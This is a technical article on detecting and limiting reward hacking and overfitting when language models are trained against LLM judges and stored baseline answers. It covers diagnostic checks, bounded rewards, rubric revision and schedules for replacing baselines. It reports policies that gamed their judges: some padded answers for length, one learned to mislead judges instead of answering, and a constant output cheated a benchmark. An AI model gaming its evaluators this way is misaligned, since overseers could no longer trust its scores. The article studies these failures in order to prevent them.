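A direct test of baseline overfitting would be to train a policy against one stored answer per prompt, then have the same judge compare the policy's answers with held-out baselines for the same prompts. No published study appears to have done this for written answers, so the size of the problem is unknown. The closest evidence comes from games, where the rules decide who wins, so there is no judge to exploit.

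Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Evaluation*, had a language model repeatedly rewrite programs that play three-a-side capture the flag. After 400 rounds, they tested the programs in 20 games against each of five familiar and five held-out opponents. ShinkaEvolve, a method that doesn't add new opponents as its programs improve, won 78.0 percent of games against the familiar opponents and 34.2 percent against the held-out ones. The team's own method, FAMOU, which adds its best programs to the pool of opponents, won about 74 percent and 61.7 percent respectively.

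This closely resembles the two-policy example. Judged only against the familiar opponents, ShinkaEvolve's programs would look better, but FAMOU's were far better against new ones. The held-out opponents may have been harder, but both methods faced the same ones. The figures are averages of three runs, and FAMOU also used more computation, tested its candidates more thoroughly and gave extra weight to its hardest opponent. The larger pool may therefore not explain the whole difference.

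The board game Go provides a more extreme case. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a policy against a fixed copy of KataGo, a program that plays better than any human. The policy won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo by getting it to make serious blunders, yet lost to human amateurs.

Baseline overfitting is probably milder in writing, because the baseline story is already written and the policy can't cause new mistakes in it. The policy also learns about the baseline story only through wins and losses, so it can most easily exploit weaknesses that many baseline answers share, such as one model's habit of ending stories abruptly. Taking the baseline answers from several models should make such shared weaknesses less common.

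### Judge overfitting is better documented

Zhao and colleagues also trained their 7-billion-parameter policy against stored answers from Llama-3.1-70B, a model ten times its size. Its results on AlpacaEval 2.0 were:

| Training step | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.35% | 33.59% | −0.2 points |
| 100 | 43.54% | 36.22% | 7.3 points |
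| 300 | 46.58% | 35.41% | 11.2 points |
| 500 | 47.83% | 31.86% | 16.0 points |

After step 100, the raw win rate kept rising while the length-controlled rate fell, ending below that of the untrained model. Zhao and colleagues cite the step-100 results as evidence that their method works across model families, but by step 500 the length-controlled gain had disappeared. The final shortfall of 1.7 points is about one standard error and could be chance. The fall of 4.4 points since step 100 is less likely to be chance, although it comes from a single run.

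The raw gain carried over to AlpacaEval, which has different prompts and compares answers with GPT-4-Turbo's, so these results don't show overfitting to the baseline. More likely, the policy learned to write longer answers, which both the training judge and AlpacaEval's judge rated higher.

The length guard, set at 300 words over the opponent's answer, stops answers from growing without limit, but the policy still has an incentive to use all 300 extra words. Suppose the judge's bias toward length is worth 0.2 points of quality per 100 words. An answer that is no better than its opponent but 300 words longer would then win about 65 percent of the time. A penalty that grew with every extra word would weaken this incentive, though too large a penalty would make the policy's answers too short.

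In a more worrying case, Liu, Yu and colleagues (*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, March 2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B with a judge that reasoned before scoring each answer from 0 to 9. On the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, the trained policy scored 89.6 percent against Gemini-2.0-flash, slightly above the much larger DeepSeek-R1 at 89.2 percent. The researchers then read 100 of the policy's outputs from their own tests and found that it had learned to mislead judges instead of answering the requests.

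The training used no baseline answer, so this was purely overfitting to the judge. The benchmark used a different judge (GPT-4.1), new prompts and a baseline absent from training, but it still didn't expose the problem. Training against a stored baseline answer probably wouldn't have prevented the overfitting, since a fixed reference only delayed reward hacking in the *Echo-N1* experiments.

A separate reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, did expose the failure when the training judge gave its score without reasoning. The policies got nearly perfect scores from the training judge, while their scores from the reference judge eventually fell. The reasoning judge had been trained on gpt-oss-120b's own reasoning, which may be why the reference judge missed the deception in the other runs, but that doesn't explain why GPT-4.1 missed it too. The one warning sign in those runs was that the reference judge's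 scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, which is a good reason to read the outputs.

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) showed that a constant output, the same text whatever the request, could reach a length-controlled win rate of 86.5 percent on AlpacaEval 2.0. Length control corrects for only one of a judge's biases. A quick test for this failure is to give the judge the policy's answers with the wrong prompts. A library story given in reply to a request for travel advice should lose to the baseline almost every time.

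A judge that compares one story at a time with a baseline also can't detect repetition across stories. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained policies for creative writing with one judge and rated them with another. In one setting, 94 percent of the outputs from the highest-rated checkpoint had the same opening line. Counting repeated openings would catch this without a judge.

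Choosing the judge that does best on a fixed test is not a reliable defence. Raychev and colleagues found that an earlier version of one judge, with 79.2 percent accuracy, produced a better policy, as scored by their reference judge, than a later version with 82.3 percent. The fixed test used stories written by people, whereas during training the judge assessed stories from a policy that was learning to score well with it.

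### Memorised prompts

The clearest evidence of memorisation comes from mathematics, where a program can check each answer. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), success on the training problems and accuracy on a separate test at first improved together. After the fifth pass through the training problems, training success rose from 68.7 to 77.1 percent, while test accuracy levelled off at around 72 percent. A developer who watched only training success would have missed that this gain didn't carry over to new problems.

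A fixed baseline answer could make this worse. If the policy is trained on the same prompt many times, it can learn what beats that prompt's baseline answer, even if no other baseline answer has the same weakness. The risk is greatest when the set of prompts is small and training makes many passes through it.

### Checking a rising win rate

To tell the failures apart, a developer should start from the training conditions and change one thing at a time:

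1. Before training, set some prompts aside. Collect baseline answers to them from the same source as the training baselines. For all prompts, also collect held-out baselines from several other models. Measure the starting model's win rate in every condition below.
2. During training, have the training judge compare the policy's answers to the training prompts with the held-out baselines.
3. Have the same judge compare the policy's answers to the new prompts with baselines from the original source.
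4. Have a judge from a different developer repeat the original comparisons, and calculate length-controlled win rates for both judges.
5. Ask people to compare answers to new prompts with held-out baselines, without telling them which answer is which. Have someone read a sample of the policy's outputs in full.

The table shows what should happen to the win rate, relative to the starting model's, if only one of the failures is present:

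| Check | Real improvement | Baseline overfitting | Judge overfitting | Memorised prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | Rises | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Held-out baselines | Rises | Flat or falls | Rises | Usually rises |
| New prompts | Rises | Rises if the baselines share a weakness | Rises | Flat |
| Different judge | Rises | Often rises | Flat or falls, unless both judges have the same bias | Rises |
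| Length control | Rises | Usually rises | Flat or falls if length is the cause | Rises |
| People, new prompts and held-out baselines | Rises | Flat or falls | Flat or falls | Flat |

Real runs may combine several failures. A policy that has learned a separate way to beat each stored answer will fail both the check with held-out baselines and the check with new prompts.

The developer should test the policy against more than one held-out baseline. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that the choice of baseline affected a benchmark's agreement with human rankings at least as much as the choice of judge. The rank correlation with human rankings differed by 0.18 to 0.31 between the best and worst baselines, depending on the judge. It differed by 0.18 across the five judges when they compared every pair of models. The developer should also save one set of held-out baselines for a final test. If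 they use that set to choose which version of the policy to keep, its results will gradually become too optimistic.

The way ties are counted can change how much human raters appear to disagree with judge models. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), a majority vote of judge models preferred the trained policy to the untrained one in 63.3 percent of comparisons, while a majority of human raters preferred it in only 50.7 percent. But the human raters declared far more ties and preferred the untrained policy in only 8.7 percent of comparisons. With ties counted as half a win, the trained policy's win rate was 75 percent with the judges and 71 percent with the human raters. Most of the apparent disagreement therefore came from how the two groups used ties, though the study was small and the raters were not experts.

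### How many comparisons a five-point gap needs

Many checks use too few samples to detect a modest failure. The table gives the sample sizes needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting a five-point difference with a one-sided test and a 5 percent false-alarm rate. The first figure comes from Don-Yehiya and colleagues, and the others follow from the standard formulas for win rates near 50 percent.

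| Question | Sample needed |
|---|---|
| Does the policy win 55 percent of comparisons that aren't ties, rather than 50? | 617 comparisons |
| Has the win rate risen by five points, measured on the same prompts before and after, if 40 percent of verdicts change? | About 980 prompts |
| Has it risen by five points, measured on different prompts before and after? | About 1,230 prompts each time |
| Is the gain against a held-out baseline five points smaller than the gain against the training baseline, if all four win rates come from different prompts? | About 2,470 prompts for each win rate |

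Testing for baseline overfitting takes the most data because it compares two gains, each with its own error. Using the same prompts throughout usually reduces the number needed. Arena-Hard-V2's 750 prompts are enough for only the simplest of these tests.

Raychev and colleagues tested one of their findings with a different judge on 80 pairs of stories. The type of policy they expected to do better won 42, or 52.5 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 41.7 to 63.1 percent, and they called the result inconclusive. A sample of 80 pairs can reliably detect a true win rate of about 64 percent, but not one of 55 percent.

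Catching a blatant failure requires reading far fewer outputs. If 3 percent of a policy's answers contain an obvious trick, a random sample of 100 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one such answer. Liu and colleagues found a policy that used the same deception consistently across the 100 outputs they read, so a handful would have been enough to reveal it.

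## When a ceiling on the reward is useful

A policy learns to exploit a judge's errors because doing so raises its reward. When an answer is almost certain to beat the baseline, making it look slightly better to the judge adds almost nothing to the reward, so saturation removes much of the incentive to exploit those errors.

Judges are least reliable on answers unlike those they were trained on, and a policy in training eventually writes such answers. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared a reward model's winning probabilities with DeepSeek-V3's verdicts. The two rose together until the reward model's probability reached about 0.8, and then the relationship weakened. A policy that pushes this probability from 0.8 to 0.99 may be improving its answers or only exploiting the reward model's errors.

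### Flattening the reward above a good answer

The idea of flattening the reward above a reference answer comes from Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*. They call an answer good if it would beat the reference, and they want a policy that favours answers in proportion to their probability of being good. In Zhang and Ranganath's formula, the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(u/β), where u is the reward. With β equal to 1, this gives the desired policy if the reward is the log of the probability of beating the reference:

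$$u = \log \sigma(r - r_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here r is the reward model's score for the answer, and r_ref is its score for the reference. This reward rises almost point for point with r when r is well below r_ref, and is nearly flat when r is well above it.

Suppose one answer beats the reference 99 percent of the time and another 99.9 percent, a difference a reader would hardly notice. With a penalty of 1, training on the raw score makes the second answer 10 times as probable relative to the first as it was in the starting model, while the transformed reward makes it only 1.01 times as probable. The experiments used penalties well below 1, which magnify the effect. At a penalty of 0.1, the factors would be about 11 billion and 1.09.

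By default, Wang and colleagues set the reference at the 85th percentile of the scores for the starting model's answers. They drew 64 answers to each prompt, scored them and trained two small predictors to estimate the mean and spread of the scores. The reference is therefore a score, not a stored answer. It should match a good answer that the policy can achieve, in a range where the reward model's predictions are still informative.

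The reference score has to suit the prompt. A policy trained using the log formula with a reference score of zero for every prompt did worse than one trained on the raw reward. A fixed score can be too low for some prompts, so the reward flattens early, and too high for others, so it never flattens.

The tests used PPO on a small PaLM 2 model and conversations rated for helpfulness or harmlessness. At every distance from the starting model, the transformed reward produced higher win rates than the raw one, according to both a larger reward model and a PaLM 2 judge. It also led to fewer very low scores and less use of two tricks that earned high rewards, formatting answers as lists and telling people to consult a professional. The reward models had only 220 million parameters and were probably easy to exploit, so a ceiling may help less when the reward comes from a stronger judge.

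### Adding several rewards

A ceiling also stops an excellent score on one quality from making up for a poor score on another. Suppose a developer wants answers that are both helpful and harmless. One answer has a 90 percent chance of beating the reference on each quality. Another has a 99 percent chance on harmlessness but only 45 percent on helpfulness.

The balanced answer's raw scores are 2.2 points above the references' on each quality, while the lopsided answer's are 4.6 above on one and 0.2 below on the other. The total is 4.4 for both answers, so training on the sum would not favour either. Adding the logs of the winning probabilities amounts to multiplying the probabilities, which gives 0.81 for the balanced answer and 0.45 for the lopsided one. If the two judgments are independent, this product is the probability that an answer is good in both respects. With a penalty strength of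 1, training on the summed logs multiplies the probability of the balanced answer relative to the lopsided one by 1.8. Adding the plain winning probabilities also favours the balanced answer, but only by a factor of about 1.4.

Wang and colleagues also found an advantage when they picked the best of up to 191 samples without any training. The advantage appeared even when the chosen answers stayed close to the starting model's usual output, where there is little reward hacking to prevent. Combining the rewards this way therefore seems to help for reasons beyond preventing reward hacking.

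### A bounded reward in training

Fu and colleagues use the winning probability itself, averaged over M reference answers from the starting model:

$$r_{\mathrm{RL}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma\big(r - r_{\mathrm{ref}}^{m}\big)$$

This is a win-rate reward with a reward model as the judge. It is steepest when the policy's answer and the reference are equally good, which is roughly where training starts. It also stays between 0 and 1, so PPO's value model can predict it more easily.

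They trained Gemma2-2B, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, for one pass through about 33,000 examples. The table shows the AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate against the starting model, as judged by DeepSeek-V3.

| Training reward | Length-controlled win rate | Average answer length | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.0% | 899 | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 2,008 | 1.93 |
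| Log of the winning probability | 47.6% | 1,556 | 4.82 |
| Score rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 | 4.88 |
| Winning probability | 70.8% | 1,207 | 5.06 |

The policy trained on the raw score became useless. When asked for slides about chip design, it produced a meaningless string of aerospace and computing terms. Capping the raw score reduced the damage. This is more direct evidence for a ceiling, because the cap was the only change to the reward.

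The poor result for the log reward conflicts with the 2024 findings. One possible reason is that this reward has an upper limit but no lower one, so bad answers can still produce large negative rewards that destabilize the value model. The KL penalty was also only 0.005, weaker than any Wang and colleagues used.

A single reference answer worked about as well as ten. In a second pass through the data, the win rate fell with the rescaled score as the reward but held up with the winning probability. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their reward does little to improve the best checkpoint of a run. It mainly keeps the policy good for longer, so the developer can be less exact about when to stop training. They suggest stopping when the training reward levels off, but a reward based on a weak baseline answer levels off even if the policy could still improve.

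The benefit was smaller with GRPO. When Llama-3.1-8B trained on the raw score, its win rate fell from about 68 to 52 percent while the reward kept rising. With the bounded reward, its win rate fell only to about 62 percent. For Qwen3-4B, the raw score gave a slightly higher final win rate than the bounded reward, 84 percent against 81.

Fu and colleagues suggest that this is because GRPO has no value model to stabilise. Another likely reason is that GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation partly undoes the flattening, so the updates continue near the ceiling.

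### How high the ceiling should be

In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove which reward between 0 and a fixed maximum leads to the best policy under a KL penalty. It gives the maximum to every answer above a quality threshold and 0 to every answer below it, which is the same form as a hard verdict against a baseline answer. The best threshold for each prompt is the average true quality of the answers that the final policy will write.

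A calculation shows what a lower threshold costs. Measure quality as a percentile of the starting model's answers, and assume a perfect judge, a reward of 1 or 0, a KL penalty of 0.1 and perfect optimisation:

| Baseline answer's percentile | Final win rate | Average percentile of the final policy's answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Over 99.9% | 75.0 |
| 85 | Over 99.9% | 92.5 |
| 99.3 (best threshold) | 99.3% | 99.3 |
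| 99.9 | 95.7% | 97.8 |

A developer therefore can't tell from a nearly perfect win rate whether the ceiling is good or low. But they can't just start with the best threshold, because the untrained policy would lose all eight comparisons in about 95 percent of groups.

Their experiments steered a model's choice of words as it wrote, without training it. With one steering method, capping the reward lowered the average score from 3.10 to 2.96, almost the same as the unsteered model's 2.95. With another, capping raised the score slightly, from 3.26 to 3.29. A smoothed threshold chosen for each prompt did better with both methods, scoring 3.37 and 3.40. A plain cap gives the same reward to all answers that exceed it, whether they are excellent or merely acceptable.

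### The case for a better judge

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that the remedy for errors at the top of the scale is a judge that ranks the best answers correctly. In their theory, quality is again a percentile of the starting model's answers. The judge's scores have the same distribution as true quality but may put the answers in the wrong order. The final policy's average quality is

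a weighted average of true quality:

$$\int_0^1 w(t)\,q(t)\,dt, \qquad w(t) \propto e^{t/\beta}$$

Here q(t) is the true quality of the answer that the judge places at percentile t, the weights w(t) average 1, and β is again the strength of the KL penalty. Because the weights grow exponentially, at β = 0.1 the tenth of answers that the judge ranks highest receive 63 percent of the final policy's probability, and the bottom half receive less than 1 percent. Training with a judge that ranks only the top tenth correctly can therefore still produce a nearly optimal policy.

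The theorem's assumptions rule out ties, so it doesn't show that a ceiling is harmful, but the same reasoning extends to a flat reward. Suppose optimisation is so strong that the policy writes only the answers with the highest reward. With a correct judge, it reaches the 100th percentile. With a judge that reverses the order of the top tenth, it reaches the 90th. If the reward is flat across the top tenth, its answers average the 95th. A ceiling is therefore the better remedy only when the judge ranks winning answers worse than chance.

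In the experiments, the judge checked each answer against a weighted list of criteria, called a rubric. GPT-4.1 wrote the first version of the rubric from the prompt alone. That version's scores matched GPT-4.1's preferences on 66.2 percent of pairs of answers from a weaker model but only 40.3 percent of pairs from a stronger one. Ties counted as errors, so the second figure doesn't mean the rubric usually gave the worse answer a higher score.

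Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 compare pairs of answers, identify what set them apart and revise the rubric. In one medical example, two answers each scored 18 out of 20. The revised rubric gave credit for saying that the patient needed an urgent scan, which only one answer did, and the scores became 25 and 22 out of 27. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on each version and measured its win rate against Qwen3-8B:

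| Answers used to revise the rubric | Agreement on strong pairs | Health win rate | Finance win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| One pair from a good model | 42.2% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| One pair from a stronger model | 45.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Four pairs from the stronger model | 49.2% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
| Four pairs from 16 strong models | 47.9% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

Better agreement on strong pairs was mostly associated with a better policy, although the last row shows that agreement doesn't explain everything. GPT-4.1 both revised the rubrics and judged the results, which could have inflated the gains. But the score on HealthBench, a medical test with criteria written by experts, also rose, from 0.300 to 0.351. In longer runs, the better rubrics delayed the decline in quality but did not prevent it. The evidence is weaker for stories, because the team excluded creative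 writing from the general prompts it selected by hand.

*RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar remedy on video scripts, which are closer to fiction. Whenever all the policy's scripts for a prompt earned full marks on a criterion, GPT-5.4 could replace that criterion with one that addressed a remaining difference in quality. The final score, averaged over four training seeds, was 75.80 out of 100, compared with 71.98 for a fixed rubric. Using criteria that rewarded desired qualities, instead of ones that penalised observed flaws, lowered the score to 73.96.

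They also tried a version with one rubric for all scripts of the same type. In a test of that version, they continued training from the same checkpoint with either the old rubric or a revised one, and the revised rubric gave better results for all three types of video. A developer can use the same test to check whether a new judge is worth adopting.

### Stop, improve the judge or raise the baseline

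When a run saturates, the developer should look at independent checks, such as win rates against held-out baselines, scored by a different judge. If these are still rising, the developer should raise the baseline, and if they are falling, stop the run. If they are flat, the developer should test whether the judge used for the reward can rank the winning answers. People can compare pairs of answers that both beat the baseline, and the developer can measure how often the judge agrees with them. If it does little better than chance, the developer should improve the judge. If it ranks the answers well, the developer should raise the baseline, because the win rate against the current one misses differences that the judge can detect.

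When a group's answers get almost the same reward, it helps to check whether the answers differ before concluding that the judge is at fault. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* does this automatically by measuring repeated three-word sequences and similarity of meaning within each group. If the answers are nearly identical, it leaves the group out of training. If they vary but get almost the same reward, it saves the group for improving the rubric.

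The developer also needs a rule for deciding when a fall in the evaluation score is real. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) stops a run when its score on an independent evaluation falls twice in a row, and keeps the best checkpoint. In the paper's simulations, 98 percent of the runs this rule stopped were getting worse, and it stopped 1.5 percent of healthy runs. Stopping when the training loss levelled off missed 62 percent of the bad runs and stopped 25 percent of the healthy ones.

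Those simulations assumed that quality in a bad run rises to a peak and then declines, so real runs may be harder to classify. If quality is flat and the measurement errors are independent, three successive scores will be in descending order one time in six. To count as evidence of a real decline, the total fall should therefore be larger than chance would explain.

Here are three invented runs of the library-story policy. Each win rate comes from 1,000 prompts, and the agreement figure comes from 200 pairs of winning stories.

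| Run | Wins against the training baseline, three checks | Wins against held-out baselines, same checks | Judge agrees with people | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still improving | 96, 97, 98% | 58, 61, 65% | 68% | Raise the baseline |
| Stalled | 97, 97, 98% | 61, 62, 61% | 52% | Improve the judge |
| Getting worse | 97, 98, 99% | 66, 62, 57% | 51% | Stop |

In the improving run, the held-out win rate has risen by seven points, about three standard errors. The judge can also distinguish good stories from better ones, but the training baseline is now too weak for the reward to reflect the difference. Replacing it with a story that the policy beats perhaps a third of the time would restore the training signal.

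A better baseline story would not help the stalled run. It would produce losses again, but the judge would assign them almost at random, since its 52 percent agreement with people is no better than chance. The developer should read the pairs on which people and the judge disagree. For example, if people prefer endings that follow from the man's own choices, the developer can add that to the judge's instructions, test the agreement on new pairs and continue from the same checkpoint with both the old and new judges.

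In the worsening run, the held-out win rate has dropped nine points while the training win rate has risen. The developer should stop the run, return to the checkpoint that scored 66 percent and find out what the judge has been rewarding. If the developer restarted with a better baseline story but the same judge, the model could still exploit the judge's flaw.

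## Replacing the baseline answer as the model improves

When the policy beats a baseline answer nearly every time but the judge can still rank the winning answers, the developer needs a stronger baseline. The simplest way to introduce one is to start a new run. The AI company Reflection did this with its model Beam, which it trained on advice and general-knowledge questions using one fixed baseline answer per prompt. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that the easiest baseline answers were saturated from the start, and those from mid-sized models by the end of training.

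With Reflection's first training recipe, the model improved for a while, then collapsed as it exploited the judge. The second recipe used stronger baseline answers and judges, and the model reached higher ratings but levelled off early. With the third, which also fixed some reward hacks, ratings rose throughout. Reflection changed the judges and the baseline answers together, so we can't tell from these runs how much the better baseline answers contributed.

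Other teams replace the baseline answer during a run, which avoids starting again but makes the training record harder to read.

### Moving up a list, one prompt at a time

Lei and colleagues give every prompt its own schedule:

1. Before training, a judge grades the stored answers to each prompt and sorts them from worst to best. The list includes an answer from the starting model, so that early wins are possible.
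2. The policy writes an answer, and the judge compares it with the lowest-ranked stored answer.
3. If the policy wins, the next answer on the list becomes the baseline for that prompt. After a tie or a loss, the baseline stays the same.
4. Once a prompt reaches the last answer on its list, it stays there. No prompt ever moves back down.

The library story might therefore be on its third baseline answer while a legal letter is still on its first. The policy needs no extra answers to measure difficulty, because the comparisons that produce the reward also determine when each baseline is replaced.

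Most prompts probably never reached the top of their lists. Training ran for about 400 steps with 32 prompts each, or 12,800 comparisons spread over 3,000 prompts. Each prompt therefore came up about four times, and reaching the top of a list of five answers takes four wins. The schedule would almost never have compared the policy with the best answer, which may explain why it avoided the damage that the best available answers did as a fixed baseline.

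Lei and colleagues compared their schedule with mixing all the training data without a schedule, and with a static schedule that split the data into two parts by difficulty. The table shows averages over three writing benchmarks, with the spread between repeated evaluations.

| Schedule | Average score | Gain over no reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 82.17 ± 0.10 | – |
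| None | 83.41 ± 0.23 | 1.24 |
| Static | 83.83 ± 0.54 | 1.66 |
| Dynamic, prompt by prompt | 84.49 ± 0.37 | 2.32 |

Training without any schedule produced more than half of the gain. The dynamic schedule beat unscheduled training by 1.08 points, which is well outside the spread, but it beat the static schedule by 0.66, which is about as large as the two spreads combined. A second run with a different random seed could also change the order.

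The ablation also omits the most useful comparison, which is between the dynamic schedule and a well-chosen fixed baseline trained on the same prompts. The closest run used fixed answers from Qwen-Plus and only half the prompts. It scored 86.98 on WritingBench, compared with 87.23 for the dynamic schedule. The difference of 0.25 is about the size of the spread, so it is still unclear whether the schedule is better than a good fixed baseline.

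### The trouble with promoting after one win

A single win is weak evidence that the policy has become too strong for a baseline answer. If the policy wins each try with probability p, its chance of at least one win in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If one win is enough to replace the baseline answer, a policy that wins only 30 percent of the time has an 83 percent chance of replacing it within five tries. At that win rate, the old baseline answer was still close to ideal, and its replacement may be too strong.

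The rule would be worse with GRPO if any win in a group counted, because with eight answers per group the same policy would have a 94 percent chance of promotion on its first visit to the prompt. Judge errors add to the problem: if the judge scores 5 percent of deserved losses as wins, a policy that never deserves to win still has a 19 percent chance of promotion in four tries.

Allowing prompts to move back down would limit the harm. For example, a developer could restore the previous baseline answer after eight straight losses. A policy that wins 27 percent of the time would trigger this rule by bad luck in about 8 percent of groups of eight, while one that wins 2 percent of the time would trigger it in about 85 percent.

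A related method provides some evidence that dropping outdated answers helps. *HuatuoGPT-3* (2026), on adapting models to specialist domains, mixes a teacher model's answers into the policy's training samples. Keeping these answers throughout training led to early improvement and then saturation. Removing each one once it was no longer better than the policy's own best answer gave substantially better results. But the policy learned directly from the teacher's answers, so an outdated one could pull its writing back toward the teacher's, whereas an outdated baseline answer only stops being informative.

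### Choosing opponents by rating

Zhao and colleagues use a single rating for the policy instead of a separate schedule for each prompt. Its Elo rating starts at 1350, and the three opponents stay at 1400 (Qwen2.5-14B), 1700 (Qwen2.5-32B) and 2000 (Qwen3-8B). For each prompt in a batch, the algorithm picks an opponent at random, with probabilities that depend on the ratings, and looks up the answer that opponent wrote before training. After the batch, it updates the policy's rating:

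$$R_{\text{new}} = R + \sum_i K\,(S_i - E_i), \qquad E_i = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_i - R)/400}}$$

R is the policy's rating and R_i is the opponent's. S_i is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, E_i is the expected win rate, and K, which is 32 here, sets how far one result moves the rating. Against the 14-billion-parameter model, the untrained policy should win 43 percent of the time, so a win adds about 18 points and a loss subtracts about 14. The formula for E_i is the Bradley-Terry model on a different scale, although Zhao and colleagues describe their method as not relying on that model.

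Implementing the sum literally would make the rating very unstable. With one match for each of the 128 prompts in a batch, luck alone would typically move the rating by about 180 points per step. Zhao and colleagues report smooth transitions between opponents, so their implementation probably averages the results or uses fewer of them. A developer copying the method should do one or the other.

The probability of choosing opponent k falls as its rating gets further from the policy's:

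$$p(k) \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{|R - R_k|}{T}\right)$$

The temperature T controls how heavily the algorithm weights its choice toward the closest opponent. The table shows the probabilities from this formula in the order 14B, 32B and Qwen3-8B.

| Temperature | Policy rated 1350 | Policy rated 1700 | Policy rated 2000 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 / 0 / 0% | 0 / 100 / 0% | 0 / 0 / 100% |
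| 200 | 79 / 18 / 4% | 15 / 69 / 15% | 4 / 18 / 79% |
| 2000 | 38 / 33 / 28% | 32 / 37 / 32% | 28 / 33 / 38% |

Above 2000, the policy is rated higher than all three opponents, and every further point widens its lead over each of them equally, so the probabilities of choosing each opponent stop changing. The policy's final rating was 2300 at T = 200 and 2400 at T = 20. At 2400, the formula predicts that the policy beats even Qwen3-8B 91 percent of the time, so nearly half of all groups of eight would be all wins.

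### What the temperature runs showed

At T = 20, the algorithm switched abruptly from the 14-billion-parameter model to the 32-billion one around step 500, and by step 600 it was using only Qwen3-8B. The policy's AlpacaEval win rate later fell from 50.8 to 43.6 percent at step 900. At T = 200, the algorithm switched gradually and performance stayed strong. At T = 2000, it chose among the three opponents almost equally throughout, and Zhao and colleagues describe the results as consistently worse.

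The run at T = 2000 serves as a control because it had the same variety of opponents with hardly any schedule. Its weaker results suggest that matching opponents to the policy's strength adds a benefit beyond that of variety. However, each temperature seems to have had only one run.

The final ratings (2400, 2300 and 2000, from the lowest temperature to the highest) are poor evidence of writing quality. The algorithm updates only the policy's rating, so it never corrects a wrong initial guess about an opponent's rating. If Qwen3-8B is weaker than its rating of 2000 implies, a policy that faces it more often will end up with a higher rating for the same quality of writing.

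The benchmark results at step 500 are mixed. With opponents chosen by rating, the raw AlpacaEval win rate was 51.18 percent, the same as with training against the 32-billion-parameter model alone. The length-controlled rate was 38.03 percent, compared with 35.84 with the best single opponent in the pool. That 2.2-point lead is only a little larger than the standard error of one such win rate. The policy trained on scores instead of comparisons came closer, at 37.41 percent. On MT-Bench, the rating-based method scored 8.03 at step 100 and 8.04 at step 300 but 7.82 at step 500, slightly below the untrained model's 7.84.

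Zhao and colleagues attribute this last fall to the main opponent at that stage, Qwen3-8B, which they say had degraded from 8.15 to 7.86. But Qwen3-8B can't have degraded, because it was not in training and had written all its answers before the run began. The two figures match the MT-Bench scores at steps 300 and 500 of a different model, the policy trained only against Qwen3-8B.

The figures show that two policies trained against the same stored answers both got worse on MT-Bench late in training. Overfitting to those answers or to the judge could cause this, and so could ordinary noise. The policy trained against the 1.5-billion-parameter model fell by a similar amount, which makes a cause specific to Qwen3-8B less likely. Zhao and colleagues give the same explanation for the collapse at T = 20, and it fails there for the same reason. By then, the policy had trained against only one opponent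 for about 300 steps, and that opponent may no longer have been hard to beat.

Experiments on mathematics give modest support for matching opponents by strength. In *Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games* (2026), several language models compete with one another during training. Models scored 0.878 when they moved gradually to harder opponents, 0.875 when they faced the closest-rated opponent, and 0.861 when they faced the opponent whose rating differed most from their own. A model trained without competition scored 0.857. The differences are small, and about 41 percent of the contests were draws, since many answers to a mathematics problem are equally correct.

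### Waiting until the policy has clearly won

The developer can also take new baseline answers from the policy itself. The best-known precedent is DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero (2017). Its best version so far played the training games, and a new version replaced it only after winning more than 55 percent of 400 games against it. A new version that was only as good as the current best would pass that test about 2 percent of the time. AlphaGo Zero's successor, AlphaZero, dropped the test and always used the latest version.

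For writing, the developer would freeze a copy of the policy, have it answer every prompt and store the answers. Training would continue against them until the policy's win rate passed a threshold, and then the developer would freeze a new copy. The threshold can apply to each prompt or to the whole set. Requiring 12 wins in 16 comparisons on a prompt is much stricter than promoting after one win:

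| True win rate | Promoted within five tries after one win | Promoted after 12 wins in 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | under 0.01% |
| 30% | 83% | 0.03% |
| 50% | 97% | 4% |
| 75% | 99.9% | 63% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 98% |

A policy no better than the baseline answer passes this test about 4 percent of the time, or on about 115 of 3,000 prompts. Over ten separate tests of the same prompt, its chance of passing at least once rises to 32 percent. Answers in the same group also tend to win or lose together, which makes lucky streaks more common than the table implies.

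A threshold on the whole set of prompts is far more reliable. With one comparison on each of 1,000 prompts, a policy only as good as the baseline would win more than 55 percent of them less than 0.1 percent of the time. But every baseline answer then changes at once, including those the policy still can't beat. A developer could instead use the overall win rate to decide when to replace answers, then replace only those the policy usually beats.

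The new baseline answer should be the best of three samples from the frozen copy, since a single random sample may happen to be poor. Drawing two more samples takes little extra compute. The best of three beats a fresh sample from the same model about 75 percent of the time, so the policy would start again at a win rate of about 25 percent. That is close to the 27 percent that leaves plenty of room for improvement while still producing enough wins.

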